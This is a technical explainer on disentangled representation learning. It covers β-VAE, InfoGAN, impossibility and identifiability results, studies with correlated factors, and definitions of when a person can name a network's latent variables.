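# Can Humans Interpret Disentangled Representations?

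## What disentangled representations are and why people expected to read them

A neural network that processes images converts each image into a shorter list of numbers, and everything it does afterwards depends on that list. The list is the network's representation of the image, and each number in it is a latent. A single latent often has no clear meaning, because changing it changes several aspects of the image together. In a disentangled representation, each latent carries information about at most one underlying property of the scene, such as an object's size. Through the 2010s, researchers built methods for training networks towards such representations, partly because they expected people to be able to look at a latent and correctly name the property it represents.

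### One image, five factors

*dSprites* (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017) is a dataset simple enough to help define the terms. Each image is 64 by 64 pixels and shows one white shape on black. A program drew the images from five settings: shape (square, ellipse or heart), size (six values), rotation (40 values), and horizontal and vertical position (32 values each). The documentation also lists colour, but it is always white. Every combination occurs exactly once, which gives 3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 = 737,280 images.

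An image might show a heart at 0.8 of full size, turned about a quarter of the way round and placed left of centre. The heart's shape, size, rotation, horizontal position and vertical position are the image's generative factors, the properties of the world that helped to cause its pixels. Photographs also have generative factors, such as the lighting, the camera angle and the sitter's pose, but nobody has a complete list of them.

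A concept is a property that a person can recognise and name. "Heart" and "small" are concepts that happen to match dSprites factors. "Close to the edge of the picture" is an equally good concept, but it matches no single factor because it depends on both position coordinates.

The latents are a short description of the image that the network learns itself, rather than one supplied by the program or the person. A network trained on dSprites receives only the 4,096 pixel values of each image, without the settings used to generate it.

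### How a variational autoencoder describes an image

Many of the methods for disentangling start from the variational autoencoder, or VAE, which Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, designed for efficient inference on large datasets. It has two halves. The encoder takes an image $x$ and outputs, for each latent, a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, so that the image gets a small cloud of plausible codes instead of a single point. A random draw $z$ from that cloud goes to the decoder, which turns it back into an image. Training adjusts both halves together to make this quantity as large as possible:

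$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The left-hand term measures reconstruction, which is how probable the original image is under the decoder's output, averaged over draws from the cloud $q(z|x)$. The right-hand term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the cloud's distribution departs from another fixed distribution, the prior $p(z)$. Under the prior, the latents are independent and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

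The divergence penalizes latents for carrying information about the image. For Gaussian distributions, the penalty per latent is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \log \sigma^2)$. A latent that stays at $\mu = 0$, $\sigma = 1$ for every image has zero penalty but carries no information. A latent with $\mu = 2$, $\sigma = 0.1$ has a penalty of about 3.8. Training therefore favours using a latent only where it improves reconstruction by more than the penalty.

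### Raising the price: β-VAE and β-TCVAE

Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, changed one thing. They multiplied the price by a number $\beta$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

With $\beta = 1$ this is the ordinary VAE. Raising $\beta$ above 1 reduces how much information the latents can hold and pushes them more strongly towards a prior with independent components. Higgins and colleagues reasoned that if at least some of the factors behind the data are independent, the most efficient code that still reconstructs the image should give those factors separate latents. They tested this hypothesis by experiment but did not derive it. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) describes the same two effects, a lower limit on information and a more factorised code.

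Raising $\beta$ makes reconstructions blurrier, and the code can lose factors that alter only a few pixels. If $\beta$ is so high that the latents can't encode all the factors in the data, they become entangled again. The right value depends on the dataset. Higgins and colleagues used 4 for the dSprites shapes and 250 for photographs of celebrities.

The network they trained on dSprites had ten latents. One tracked horizontal position, a second tracked vertical position, and a third tracked size. Two others together encoded rotation, apparently as the cosine and sine of the angle. They mention no latent for shape, and they called the result good but not perfect.

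Why should the extra pressure have helped? Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, answered by splitting the price, averaged over the whole dataset, into three parts:

$$I_q(z;n) \;+\; \mathrm{KL}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big) \;+\; \sum_j \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_j)\,\|\,p(z_j)\big)$$

Here $n$ is the index of an image in the dataset and $q(z)$ is the distribution of the latents over all the images. The first term is the information that the latents hold about which image they came from. The final sum measures how far the distribution of each latent, taken alone, differs from its bell curve. The middle term is the total correlation, which compares the joint distribution of the latents with the one they would have if each varied independently. It is zero exactly when the latents are independent, meaning that knowing some of them gives no information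 about the others. For two on/off latents that each take either value half the time and always agree, it is $\log 2$, or one bit.

β-VAE multiplies all three parts by $\beta$, including the information about the image, which the decoder needs. The β-TCVAE of Chen, Li and colleagues multiplies only the total correlation, and so penalises dependence between latents directly. They noted that there had been no strong evidence connecting independent latents with disentangled ones, and they supplied some. Averaged over 40 random starts, β-TCVAE models with lower total correlation had clearly higher scores for disentanglement, both on dSprites and on computer-generated faces. Individual runs were much less dependable: the better half scored well and the other half could still do poorly. Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Lost in Latent Space*, later described objectives that minimise total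 correlation as struggling to disentangle reliably, and used a partly supervised task instead. Work on the idea continues, though; *Disentangling Granularity* (2025) breaks the total correlation itself into smaller pieces.

### InfoGAN

*InfoGAN* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2016) approached the problem with another kind of network, the generative adversarial network, or GAN. A GAN trains a generator to turn random numbers into images while a second network, the discriminator, tries to tell those images from real ones. Nothing in this training gives any single random number its own meaning.

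InfoGAN divides the random input into plain noise and a short code $c$, and rewards the generator when the code is recoverable from the finished image. A further network $Q$ looks at the image and guesses $c$; the better it can guess, the more information the image carries about the code. The full objective is

$$\min_{G,Q}\max_D \; V(D,G) - \lambda L_I(G,Q)$$

where $V$ is the ordinary contest between generator $G$ and discriminator $D$, $L_I$ is a lower bound on the information shared between code and image, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

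For handwritten digits, Chen, Duan and colleagues gave the code one ten-way choice and two continuous numbers. They chose ten because they knew the data contained ten digits. After training, changing the ten-way choice usually changed the digit. One of the continuous numbers changed the digit's tilt and the other changed its width. When the researchers matched each category to a digit, the code classified digits with a 5% error rate, although the network had seen no labels.

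### Three properties that are easy to run together

Papers on these methods switch quickly between calling latents independent, disentangled and interpretable, but these are different properties, and latents can have one without the others.

Independence concerns only the latents, so a researcher can estimate it from their values across a dataset without knowing how the images were generated. Checking whether a latent tracks one factor requires some knowledge of the factors. Higgins and colleagues stated that independent latents are "not necessarily disentangled". Older techniques such as principal component analysis also aim for independent components, and these do not in general line up with the generative factors. Independence alone provably cannot establish that latents match the factors. Whether someone can say what a latent means also depends on the person, and nothing in the objectives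 above refers to a person. In *Where and What?*, Zhu, Xu and Tao make a related division into informativeness, independence and interpretability, and observe that training without labels had mostly pursued the first two and rarely interpretability.

The two rotation latents from dSprites show that a latent can track a factor without being readable. Both follow rotation, but a given value of the cosine latent fits more than one angle, and the pattern repeats once per turn for the heart, twice for the ellipse and four times for the square. Someone could reasonably say that the latent relates to rotation and still be unable to tell from its value which way the heart is facing.

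A representation can also be disentangled without its factors being independent, because factors that can be changed separately may still be correlated. Higgins and colleagues imagined a program that draws apples, choosing size and colour independently, so that small red apples are as easy to make as big green ones. To extend their example, ripening in an orchard makes apples both bigger and redder, so size predicts colour across the harvest. Size and colour are still two factors, because painting an apple red does not change its size.

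Painting the apple is an intervention because someone sets one factor to a chosen value, regardless of what would normally determine it. The orchard photographs alone show only that big apples tend to be red, while painting an apple shows that its colour can change without its size changing. Since size and colour are correlated in the photographs, a faithful representation would have correlated latents for them, but a penalty on total correlation discourages that correlation.

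Chen, Li and colleagues also took disentangling to mean that each factor can act on the result separately, even when biased sampling makes some combinations more common than others. They tested this on computer-generated faces that varied only in pose, through two factors, and skewed the dataset so that the most common combination was up to four times as frequent as the rarest. β-TCVAE could still produce a disentangled model on every version of the dataset, but it was less likely to do so when the sampling was biased. This is modest support, because the skew was mild and there were only two factors.

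### Latent traversals

Researchers usually find out what a latent does by making a latent traversal. They encode an image or draw a random code, then vary one latent while holding the others fixed. Decoding at each step gives a row of pictures. If a heart in the pictures slides from left to right and nothing else changes, they label the latent "horizontal position".

A traversal resembles an intervention, but it changes the network's description of the world rather than the world itself. Moving a latent and watching the picture tests the decoder, while testing the encoder means changing the object, for example by painting an apple, and watching which latents respond. The label also comes from a person looking at a handful of rows, often over a range somebody chose. Chen, Duan and colleagues ran their digit traversals from −2 to 2 after training on −1 to 1 and still got sensible digits, which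 is some evidence that the code had captured tilt and width in general, not just in the training examples.

### Why researchers expected the latents to be readable

The expectation that people could read disentangled representations came more from an argument about how machines learn than from one about what people can understand. *Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012), a review that Higgins and colleagues cite for their definition of disentanglement, argues that an AI can understand the world only if it learns to "identify and disentangle the underlying explanatory factors" in its sensory data. The reasons it gives are mostly practical. Any one task depends on some subset of the factors, so a network that has separated them can reuse what it learned on other tasks. *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) goes further, claiming that separating the factors would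 almost solve the learning problem, because each new task would then need only a simple function of a few latents.

Bengio and colleagues assumed that different classes of object occupy well-separated regions of the data, with little in between. At one point in the review, they connected this to people, saying it was consistent with the idea that humans have named categories because brains discovered that structure and culture passed it on. If that is right, a machine that finds the same structure in the data should arrive at categories that already have names. This reasoning is about categories such as "dog" and "chair", and it applies less obviously to a continuous latent variable.

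Chen, Duan and colleagues gave a more direct reason. They wrote that many domains naturally decompose into semantically meaningful factors. For handwritten digits, these include identity, angle and stroke thickness, which are both independent and salient. If a model has a few independent codes and its images must depend on them, the codes should come to represent the salient factors. They acknowledged that good images don't guarantee this, since a perfect generative model can have arbitrarily bad representations.

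Higgins and colleagues saw an "interpretable factorised representation" as a step towards machines that learn and reason as humans do. The interpretability they reported rested partly on their assumption that the generative factors were themselves interpretable. It also depended on their measure, which counted a representation as interpretable when a very simple linear classifier, rather than a human reader, could identify the factor from the latents.

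The remaining evidence was traversals that the researchers had labelled themselves. These show that the methods can find factors people recognise, but they are weaker evidence of how often that happens. For each factor in its computer-generated faces and chairs, for example, the InfoGAN paper shows whichever of five runs most resembled earlier results from a supervised system. An outsider asked to name the latents from a single run would find it harder.

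Other researchers soon came to share this expectation. *Towards Grounding Conceptual Spaces in Neural Representations* (2017) proposes InfoGAN's latents as the interpretable dimensions of a conceptual space, a model of the mind in which concepts are regions in a space with meaningful axes. Higgins and colleagues were more careful about their dSprites latents, writing that alignment with factors that are intuitive for humans is not guaranteed, though in their experience it was very common.

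## Why independent latents need not match any concept

Two factors are enough to show how independent latents can fail to line up with anything a person would name. Suppose every image in a dataset shows one object, whose size $g_1$ and brightness $g_2$ vary independently. Each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One network describes the images with $g_1$ and $g_2$ themselves. Another uses

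$$z_1=\frac{g_1+g_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad z_2=\frac{g_1-g_2}{\sqrt2}$$

These latents also have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their covariance is half the variance of size minus half the variance of brightness, which is zero, and for jointly Gaussian variables zero covariance means independence. The total correlation is therefore zero for both networks. The second code also loses no information, because size is $(z_1+z_2)/\sqrt2$ and brightness is $(z_1-z_2)/\sqrt2$, so a decoder that first undoes the mixing can produce the same images.

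Raising size by 1, however, moves both $z_1$ and $z_2$ by 0.71. In a latent traversal of $z_1$, the object grows and brightens together, and in a traversal of $z_2$, it grows and darkens. Size accounts for half of the variance of $z_1$, so someone who called $z_1$ "size" would misread individual images. For example, an object of size 2 and average brightness has the same $z_1$, about 1.41, as an object of size 1 and brightness 1.

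The second code is a rotation of the first by 45 degrees, with one axis flipped. Any other angle also gives independent latents, but almost none of those angles keep size and brightness in separate latents. The same problem affects recent networks that learn by predicting the representation of the next observation, without reconstructing images. *DSReg* (2026) explains that when the underlying variables are Gaussian, the existing guarantee is only that such networks recover them up to a rotation, and that no criterion based on the distribution of the latents can do better.

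### The impossibility result for nonlinear models

The joint distribution of independent Gaussian variables with equal variance stays the same when rotated. Most other distributions change, and independent component analysis, a family of methods for separating mixed signals, uses this fact. It can recover the sources if they are independent and non-Gaussian and the mixing is linear. But images depend on their factors in nonlinear ways, and Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that the data do not in general determine the sources when the mixing can be nonlinear.

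Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a version aimed directly at disentanglement. Take any two or more independent latents $z$ with a probability density. There are infinitely many one-to-one maps $f$ for which $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$, and yet

$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z_j}\neq 0 \quad\text{for all } i \text{ and } j$$

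almost everywhere, so that changing any one of the old latents changes all the new ones.

The proof extends the rotation to distributions of other shapes. It first replaces each latent by its percentile, and then each percentile by the value at that percentile of a bell curve. The latents are now independent and Gaussian, so a rotation leaves their distribution alone. Reversing the first two steps restores the original shape:

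$$f(z)=F^{-1}\big(\Phi(A\,\Phi^{-1}(F(z)))\big)$$

Here $F$ turns each latent into its percentile, $\Phi$ does the same for a standard normal variable, and $A$ is a rotation or reflection matrix with no zero entries.

Suppose two independent latents are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and $A$ is the mixing from the size and brightness example. The point (0.5, 0.5) does not move. The point (0.84, 0.5) becomes (1, 0) on the bell-curve scale, (0.71, 0.71) after mixing, and (0.76, 0.76) back on the original scale. Changing only the first latent from 0.5 to 0.84 therefore moves both new latents from 0.5 to 0.76, although the new latents are still independent and evenly spread.

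If a decoder undoes $f$ before generating an image, the new latents produce the same distribution of images as the old ones. A method that receives only images therefore can't distinguish the two sets of latents, even with more images of the same kind. Whatever code it learns must be entangled with respect to at least one set.

A network can still learn an unmixed code despite the theorem. Locatello and colleagues concluded that learning one without labels requires inductive biases, or built-in preferences for some solutions over others, that suit the dataset. Real data may well have structure that a suitable method could exploit.

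### Twelve thousand trained models

To test how well the existing preferences worked, Locatello and colleagues trained six methods, including β-VAE and β-TCVAE, on seven datasets. Four were standard collections of dSprites, cars, toys and simple three-dimensional scenes. The other three were versions of dSprites with random colours, background noise, or patches of Munch's *The Scream* behind the shapes. Every network had the same architecture and ten latents. They trained each method on each dataset at six regularisation strengths, with 50 random starts per strength, and scored the resulting models, more than 12,000 in all, on six measures of disentanglement.

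The choice of method explained on average only 37% of the variance in scores. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random start. A run with a poor setting often scored higher than one with a good setting because it had a better random start.

This variation matters because a researcher exploring new data has no reliable way to pick out the good runs. All six measures need either a substantial number of true factor values or the program that generated the data, and the researcher has neither. Locatello and colleagues found no consistent relation between the scores and quantities that need no labels, such as reconstruction error and total correlation. They also tried reusing settings chosen on one dataset. When only the random start changed, these settings did at least as well as a randomly selected model in 80.7% of trials. This fell to 59.3%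 on a different dataset, and to 54.9% when the measure was different too.

For most of these methods, the latents that a person would read were often not independent. Training penalises dependence between latents in codes sampled from each input's distribution, but researchers normally use the mean of that distribution as the representation. As regularisation increased, the total correlation of the sampled codes generally fell, while that of the means generally rose. The one exception was a method that directly penalises correlation between the means.

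The study fixed its range of settings in advance, so some methods might have done better with different settings. Its datasets were also simple, and its scores depend on how one defines disentanglement. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, emphasises that the measures do not always agree.

### Correlated factors

Concepts don't have to be independent of each other either, as the orchard apples showed. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager et al., 2020) gives the example of people's height and foot length, which are correlated.

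Height and foot length are correlated, but a VAE's prior treats latents as independent. A model with one latent for each would therefore generate very long feet on short people about as often as on tall people, so it would fit the data worse than it could. Träuble and colleagues proved that when the factors are correlated and the prior is independent, a model can match the data perfectly only if its latents are entangled. In the size and brightness example, the separated and mixed codes fitted the data equally well, but the separated code fits worse when the factors are correlated.

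Suppose height $h$ and foot length $l$, each measured in standard deviations from the average, are jointly Gaussian with a correlation of 0.8. Then

$$z_1=\frac{h+l}{1.90},\qquad z_2=\frac{h-l}{0.63}$$

are independent and fit the standard prior exactly. The first is roughly overall size. The second says how tall someone is relative to their feet, which is a real property of a person but hardly one that people have a word for.

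Träuble and colleagues found this pattern in trained networks. They introduced correlations between pairs of factors in three datasets, such as object size and viewing angle, and trained models with the same six methods that Locatello and colleagues used. When the correlation was strong, two latents typically encoded both factors, with one following the main trend and the other following departures from it.

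They measured how hard it was to separate each pair of factors in the latents, with higher scores meaning more entanglement. In the three-dimensional scenes with the strongest correlation, the correlated pair scored 0.38 and the typical uncorrelated pair 0.09. The gap was much smaller in the other datasets: 0.17 against 0.13 for dSprites, and 0.20 against 0.16 for images of a robot arm. The latents usually separated weakly correlated factors. Measures that average over all the factors could hide the entanglement of a correlated pair, which is a reason for caution about the favourable result that Chen, Li and colleagues reported for β-TCVAE on skewed face data.

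The entangled networks still contained the information about the separate factors. One of them could reconstruct combinations of size and angle that were absent from its training data. Träuble and colleagues used only 100 labelled examples to replace the two mixed latents with estimates of the two factors, and the score fell from 0.38 to 0.17.

Labels do not help if training still requires the latents to be independent. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) points out that a network cannot encode correlated factors in independent parts of its representation, even when every factor is labelled. The paper proposes requiring conditional independence instead, which allows correlation that comes from the factors themselves.

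### Why some axes win in practice

Defenders of these methods can reply that training favors some rotations of the latents over others. Otherwise, β-VAE would be unlikely to have found separate latents for position and size in dSprites. Träuble and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Rolinek and colleagues (2019), who traced this preference to how the VAE encodes images. For each image, it produces a distribution of codes with a separate width along each latent and no correlation between latents.

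Suppose that small changes in size alter many pixels, while small changes in brightness alter few. The best cloud is then narrow along size and wide along brightness, with widths of, say, 0.1 and 0.5. If the latents are size and brightness, the cloud can take exactly this shape. If they are 45-degree mixtures of the two, the ideal cloud lies diagonally across them, and the best untilted substitute lowers the training objective by about 0.96 per image in a simple linear model. Training therefore favours latents that separate size from brightness.

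The VAE's preference for certain axes is a good answer to the claim that success could only be luck, but it doesn't establish that those axes are concepts. Rolinek and colleagues found that the VAE aligns its latents with directions like those of principal component analysis, which depend on how strongly each direction changes the picture. If size and brightness affected the pixels equally, the ideal cloud would be round and rotating the latents would not increase the loss. Even with a preference of this kind, the results in the experiments of Locatello and colleagues evidently still depended heavily on the random start.

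### Face neurons in the monkey brain

If the brain learns to see in a way that resembles β-VAE training, perception might use the same axes that this training favours. Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021) tested part of this idea in *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*. They took existing recordings of 159 neurons from a face-processing area in two macaques, made while the animals viewed 2,100 photographs of faces, and trained β-VAEs on mirror images of the same photographs.

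Their alignment score is high when a single latent predicts a neuron's responses, and low when predicting them requires a combination of several. β-VAE scored higher than every other model they tried, including ordinary VAEs, networks trained to recognise faces, and a largely handcrafted model that was the standard in the field. It scored about as high as similarly sized subsets of the neurons.

Higgins and colleagues ran a control experiment that bears on the rotation problem. They replaced the neurons' responses with weighted sums of many neurons' responses. The alignment scores dropped sharply, even though such sums can hold much the same information about a face. The match therefore depended on the particular axes that the single neurons used.

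A newer score that needs no labels can help choose between runs. Across 400 β-VAEs, it correlated at 0.96 with alignment to the neurons, and the relation also held among networks with the same $\beta$. The researchers used this score to select the 51 networks in their main comparison, so the main results describe β-VAEs that had already passed a test for disentanglement.

The match was partial. The selected networks captured only some of the dimensions along which faces differ, and several rival models contained more information overall. For only about 10% of the neurons did a single latent explain more than half of what the best rival model with 50 numbers could explain. Higgins and colleagues attributed the small number of dimensions captured to the small dataset. The photographs were also unusually uniform: frontal, grey, evenly lit and without strong expressions.

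A match between a latent and a neuron would be evidence that the latent's axis is natural for a primate visual system, and so perhaps easy for people to notice. It would not show that the latent is a human concept, because the neurons came from monkeys and a neuron can respond along an axis that nobody has a word for. People may also base a concept such as "friendly face" on many neurons together, in which case comparing latents with single neurons would miss it.

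In the same study, 300 participants saw faces change along each of 11 latents and chose a description from 17 options, including "none of the above". On average, 32.1% agreed on the most popular label, compared with 11.82% expected by chance. Agreement ranged from 10.9% to 70.5% across latents. Some of the disagreement was between similar concepts, such as hair density and hair length, but participants also split between gender and hair length, which are clearly different. Six pilot participants had selected the options by looking at these changes, so the task was easier than naming a latent unaided. The latents aligned unusually well with single neurons, but they were only moderately easy to label.

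### What restores identifiability

Factors are identifiable when the data and the stated assumptions determine them, up to harmless changes such as reordering or rescaling. Independence alone doesn't make the factors of a nonlinear model identifiable, but several kinds of extra information do.

An auxiliary variable, such as the time or place of each observation, can be enough to separate the factors. Suppose the photographs of objects come from two days, and the spread of brightness doubles on the second day while the spread of size stays the same. Size and brightness are independent on both days. The mixtures $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent on the first day but have a correlation of −0.6 on the second, so requiring independence on each day rules them out. Nonlinear versions of independent component analysis use this kind of variation, which must be rich enough to separate all the factors.

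Paired examples work by showing which factors can change on their own. In *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) considered pairs of images that share some factors and differ in the rest, such as two nearby frames from a video of a robot arm. If only size differs between two images, the separated code changes in one latent and the mixed code changes in two. They proved that knowing how many factors changed, without knowing which, is enough to separate the factors. The proof assumes that the factors are independent and continuous, that the process generating the images is smooth and invertible, that data is unlimited, and that the pairs vary enough to single out each factor.

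In practice, their method doesn't need the number of changed factors. For each pair, it compares the two codes latent by latent, treats the latents that differ least as shared, and averages each shared latent's two values. Locatello and colleagues trained over 15,000 models on five datasets and reported that training on paired images reliably produced disentangled representations. Träuble and colleagues found that pairs also helped when factors were correlated, often giving perfect scores, even when no pair broke the correlation in the data.

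Other kinds of weak supervision can also help. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) works out what follows from three of them: labels for only some factors, pairs of images known to match in a factor, and pairs where we know which image has more of a factor.

Interventions, such as painting the apples, give the most direct evidence because they can break a correlation between factors. The paired-image theory treats the second image as the result of an intervention on a random subset of factors. But experimenters can't intervene on every factor. For people's height or age, they mostly have to wait for natural variation.

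### Which variables can a language model's activations reveal?

The same problem arises inside language models, which process text as lists of numbers called activations. Researchers often treat a concept such as politeness as a direction in the space of activations. According to *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026), this hypothesis does not guarantee identifiability. Sparse autoencoders, a popular way of rewriting activations as many features, don't guarantee it either without further assumptions.

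*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea of pairs to text. It compares descriptions such as "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame", which share a shape and an object but differ in appeal, colour and texture. The method encodes the difference between the activations for the two texts with as few changing latents as possible. If the latents mixed the concepts, more latents would have to change, just as rotation turned a change in size into a change in two latents.

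Under their assumptions, this recovers the changes in each varying concept up to order and scale. The concepts can be correlated and need no labels. But the model must encode them linearly, the activations must have at least as many dimensions as there are varying concepts, and no two concepts can always change together. The proof also requires the sparsity limit to equal the true average number of concepts that change, which a researcher would not know for ordinary text. Joshi and colleagues report that the method recovered concepts on several real language datasets, so it seems to tolerate some departure from these assumptions.

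*Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* (2026), which looks for hidden strategies behind a model's answers, gives a more pessimistic assessment. The classical conditions for identifiability restrict the form of the generator or add auxiliary observations. These conditions generally fail for a flexible model that is already trained, so the researcher has to choose a useful decomposition from the many that fit equally well.

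Joshi, Mueller and colleagues argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) that whether latents match concepts depends on which changes a researcher can observe or cause. If every available pair of texts changes sentiment and topic together, a method can recover their joint change but not either one separately. How finely the concepts must be separated also depends on the purpose. On their account, a yes-or-no classifier can work with activations in which the concepts are linearly mixed, steering a model may need only a block of related latents, and editing a particular piece of knowledge requires individual variables. Naming a single latent seems to require them too, because the name is of little use if an equally good solution spreads the same content over several latents.

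Even a variable that the data fully determine may have no name. Joshi and colleagues note that a model may contain structure that people have no words for, and that describing it may require new ones.

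## What a latent needs before a person can name it

A system can work well with variables that have no names, but names matter when people want it to explain a decision or take advice. Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021), in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, leave open whether AI systems need symbols for their own reasoning. But they argue that people need symbols to communicate with these systems, because the alternatives are worse. People would have to learn the machine's internal representation, or both sides would have to exchange raw data such as images, videos and records of movement.

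Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) argue in *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* that raw data puts an "intolerably high cognitive load" on people and can also be ambiguous. They give the example of a photograph of a red sports car that a network labels "positive". A map of the most important pixels would highlight the car, but it wouldn't show whether the network responded to a car, to the colour red or to sportiness.

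Giving advice through raw data is slow too. EXPAND, a system from Kambhampati's group, learns to act by trial and error, with a person who indicates which parts of the image mattered for each action. Drawing those regions by hand takes a lot of effort, so the person names the relevant objects and an object detector finds their pixels. Only the interface uses these names, and the learning system still builds its own representation from pixels.

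The symbols also have to mean something to the user already. Kambhampati and colleagues see little reason to expect that the abstractions a system develops for its own efficiency will match human ones. They suggest starting from the user's words and training a detector for each word on examples and counterexamples. Their position paper is supported by a few systems from their own laboratory. It doesn't define when a machine's variable and a person's word have the same meaning, but Marconato and colleagues provide a definition.

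### Turning knobs and watching latents

In this account, a machine and a person observe the same input $X$, such as a photograph of an apple. Generative factors $G$ cause the input. The machine converts it into latents $M$, and the person converts it into concepts $H$ such as "red" and "big".

A person's concepts need not match the factors that generated the data. A colour-blind person may have no concept for a difference in wavelength that helped cause the image, and most people know little about the biological processes that make an apple ripe. Concepts also differ from person to person, so a latent can be readable to one person but not to another. For example, an explanation for a doctor may need the word "intraepithelial", which may mean nothing to the patient.

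In name transfer, a person works out which of their words fits which latent. Marconato and colleagues compare this to using a set of knobs, each controlling one property of the world, while watching a display of the machine's latents. The person turns the size knob and the object grows. If the third latent rises and the others don't change, the person can label the third latent "size".

Changing one property of an object, such as its size, and observing which latents change tests the encoder, which a latent traversal does not. In practice, researchers usually use inputs that already have concept labels instead, and look for latents whose values match the labels. This works less well when concepts are correlated. If all the big apples in the labelled set are red and none of the small ones are, the labels for size and redness match the same latents, and nobody can tell which name belongs to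 which latent. Changing the colour of a few apples while keeping their size fixed would show which latents respond to colour.

When a network is trained on concept labels, its latents take their names from those labels. A person still has to check that the latent called "size" matches what they mean by size.

### Two conditions for a name

Marconato and colleagues begin with a simple case, in which the person's concepts are generative factors that can change separately. Concept alignment then means that every latent $M_j$ that people are supposed to read has the form

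$$M_j=\mu_j\big(G_{\pi(j)},N_j\big)$$

Here $\pi(j)$ is the one concept that belongs to latent $j$, and $N_j$ is noise independent of everything else. The function $\mu_j$ converts the concept's value into the latent's value. The definition adds two conditions, D1 and D2.

D1 requires each latent to depend on only one concept. As long as that concept stays fixed, forcing any other factor to a new value must not change the latent. This includes unnamed factors, so a latent that mixes size with some obscure property of the camera violates D1. D1 also rules out concept leakage, in which a named latent carries information that its name does not cover. Every concept must also have at least one latent. It may have several, such as one for temperature in Celsius and another in Fahrenheit, because a person can trace both back to temperature.

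D2 concerns how the latent follows its concept. Averaged over the noise, the latent must either always rise or always fall as the concept increases. In symbols, one of these two inequalities must hold for every pair of values with $g'>g$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mu_j(g',N_j)]>\mathbb{E}[\mu_j(g,N_j)]\qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathbb{E}[\mu_j(g',N_j)]<\mathbb{E}[\mu_j(g,N_j)]$$

The latent can change by uneven amounts as size increases. A latent equal to the cube of size meets the condition, and so does one equal to minus size. In both cases, someone who has seen a few examples can predict whether the latent will rise or fall when the object grows.

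Because D2 is about averages, it tolerates a lot of noise. Suppose a latent equals size plus bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of 2. Its average rises steadily with size, so the latent is aligned. But when two objects differ in size by 1, the smaller one has the higher reading about 36% of the time. "Size" is the right name for this latent, though you can't tell much about an object's size from one reading.

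The two conditions resemble identifiability. Marconato and colleagues point out that recovering the factors up to order and a monotonic change of scale is equivalent to alignment in this simple case. But identifiability results concern generative factors. If a person's concepts differ from those factors, a method can recover every factor and the person may still be unable to name any latent.

### Measuring D1 by intervention

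To connect D1 with disentanglement, Marconato and colleagues use a measure called PIDA, which they take from Suter and colleagues (2019):

$$\mathrm{PIDA}(G_i,M_j\mid g_i,g_{-i})=d\Big(p\big(M_j\mid do(G_i\leftarrow g_i)\big),\;p\big(M_j\mid do(G_i\leftarrow g_i,\,G_{-i}\leftarrow g_{-i})\big)\Big)$$

The notation $do(G_i\leftarrow g_i)$ means forcing factor $i$ to the value $g_i$, and $G_{-i}$ is all the other factors. On the left, the experimenter forces only factor $i$ and lets the others vary as usual. On the right, the experimenter forces the others too. The function $d$ measures how much the latent's distribution differs between the two. If the other factors have no influence on the latent, the difference is zero.

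EMPIDA takes the worst case over the settings of the other factors, and then averages over the values of factor $i$:

$$\mathrm{EMPIDA}(G_i,M_j)=\mathbb{E}_{g_i}\Big[\max_{g_{-i}}\mathrm{PIDA}(G_i,M_j\mid g_i,g_{-i})\Big]$$

By this definition, a representation is disentangled if every latent has at least one factor for which EMPIDA is zero. Fixing that factor prevents changes in the other factors from affecting the latent.

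In the earlier example with size and brightness, suppose an experimenter can set both anywhere from −2 to 2, both average 0, and $d$ is the difference between the means. The mixed latent is the sum of size and brightness divided by $\sqrt2$. With size forced to 1 and brightness left alone, it averages 0.71. Forcing brightness to 2 as well raises it to 2.12, a difference of 1.41. The worst difference is the same at every size, so EMPIDA for size is 1.41. By symmetry, it is also 1.41 for brightness, so fixing either factor does not stop the other from changing the latent. A latent equal to size alone has an EMPIDA of zero for size, because it stays at 1 when size is 1, whatever the brightness.

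Suter and colleagues used the difference between means in their original definition. Marconato and colleagues allow other measures of difference, because brightness might change how widely a latent's values spread without changing their mean.

D1 is equivalent to disentanglement. If a latent depends only on size and independent noise, then forcing the other factors while size stays fixed doesn't change the latent's distribution, so EMPIDA for size is zero. Conversely, because EMPIDA measures the worst case, a value of zero for size means that forcing another factor, such as brightness, to any value produces the same distribution as letting it vary. The distribution is then the same at every brightness, so the latent doesn't depend on brightness.

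The argument covers only the part of D1 that isolates each latent, not the requirement that every concept have a latent. A latent that never changes has an EMPIDA of zero for every factor, so a representation made entirely of such latents would count as disentangled. D2 excludes constant latents because they neither rise nor fall. Every aligned representation is disentangled, but a disentangled one can fail D2 in ways that make it very hard to read.

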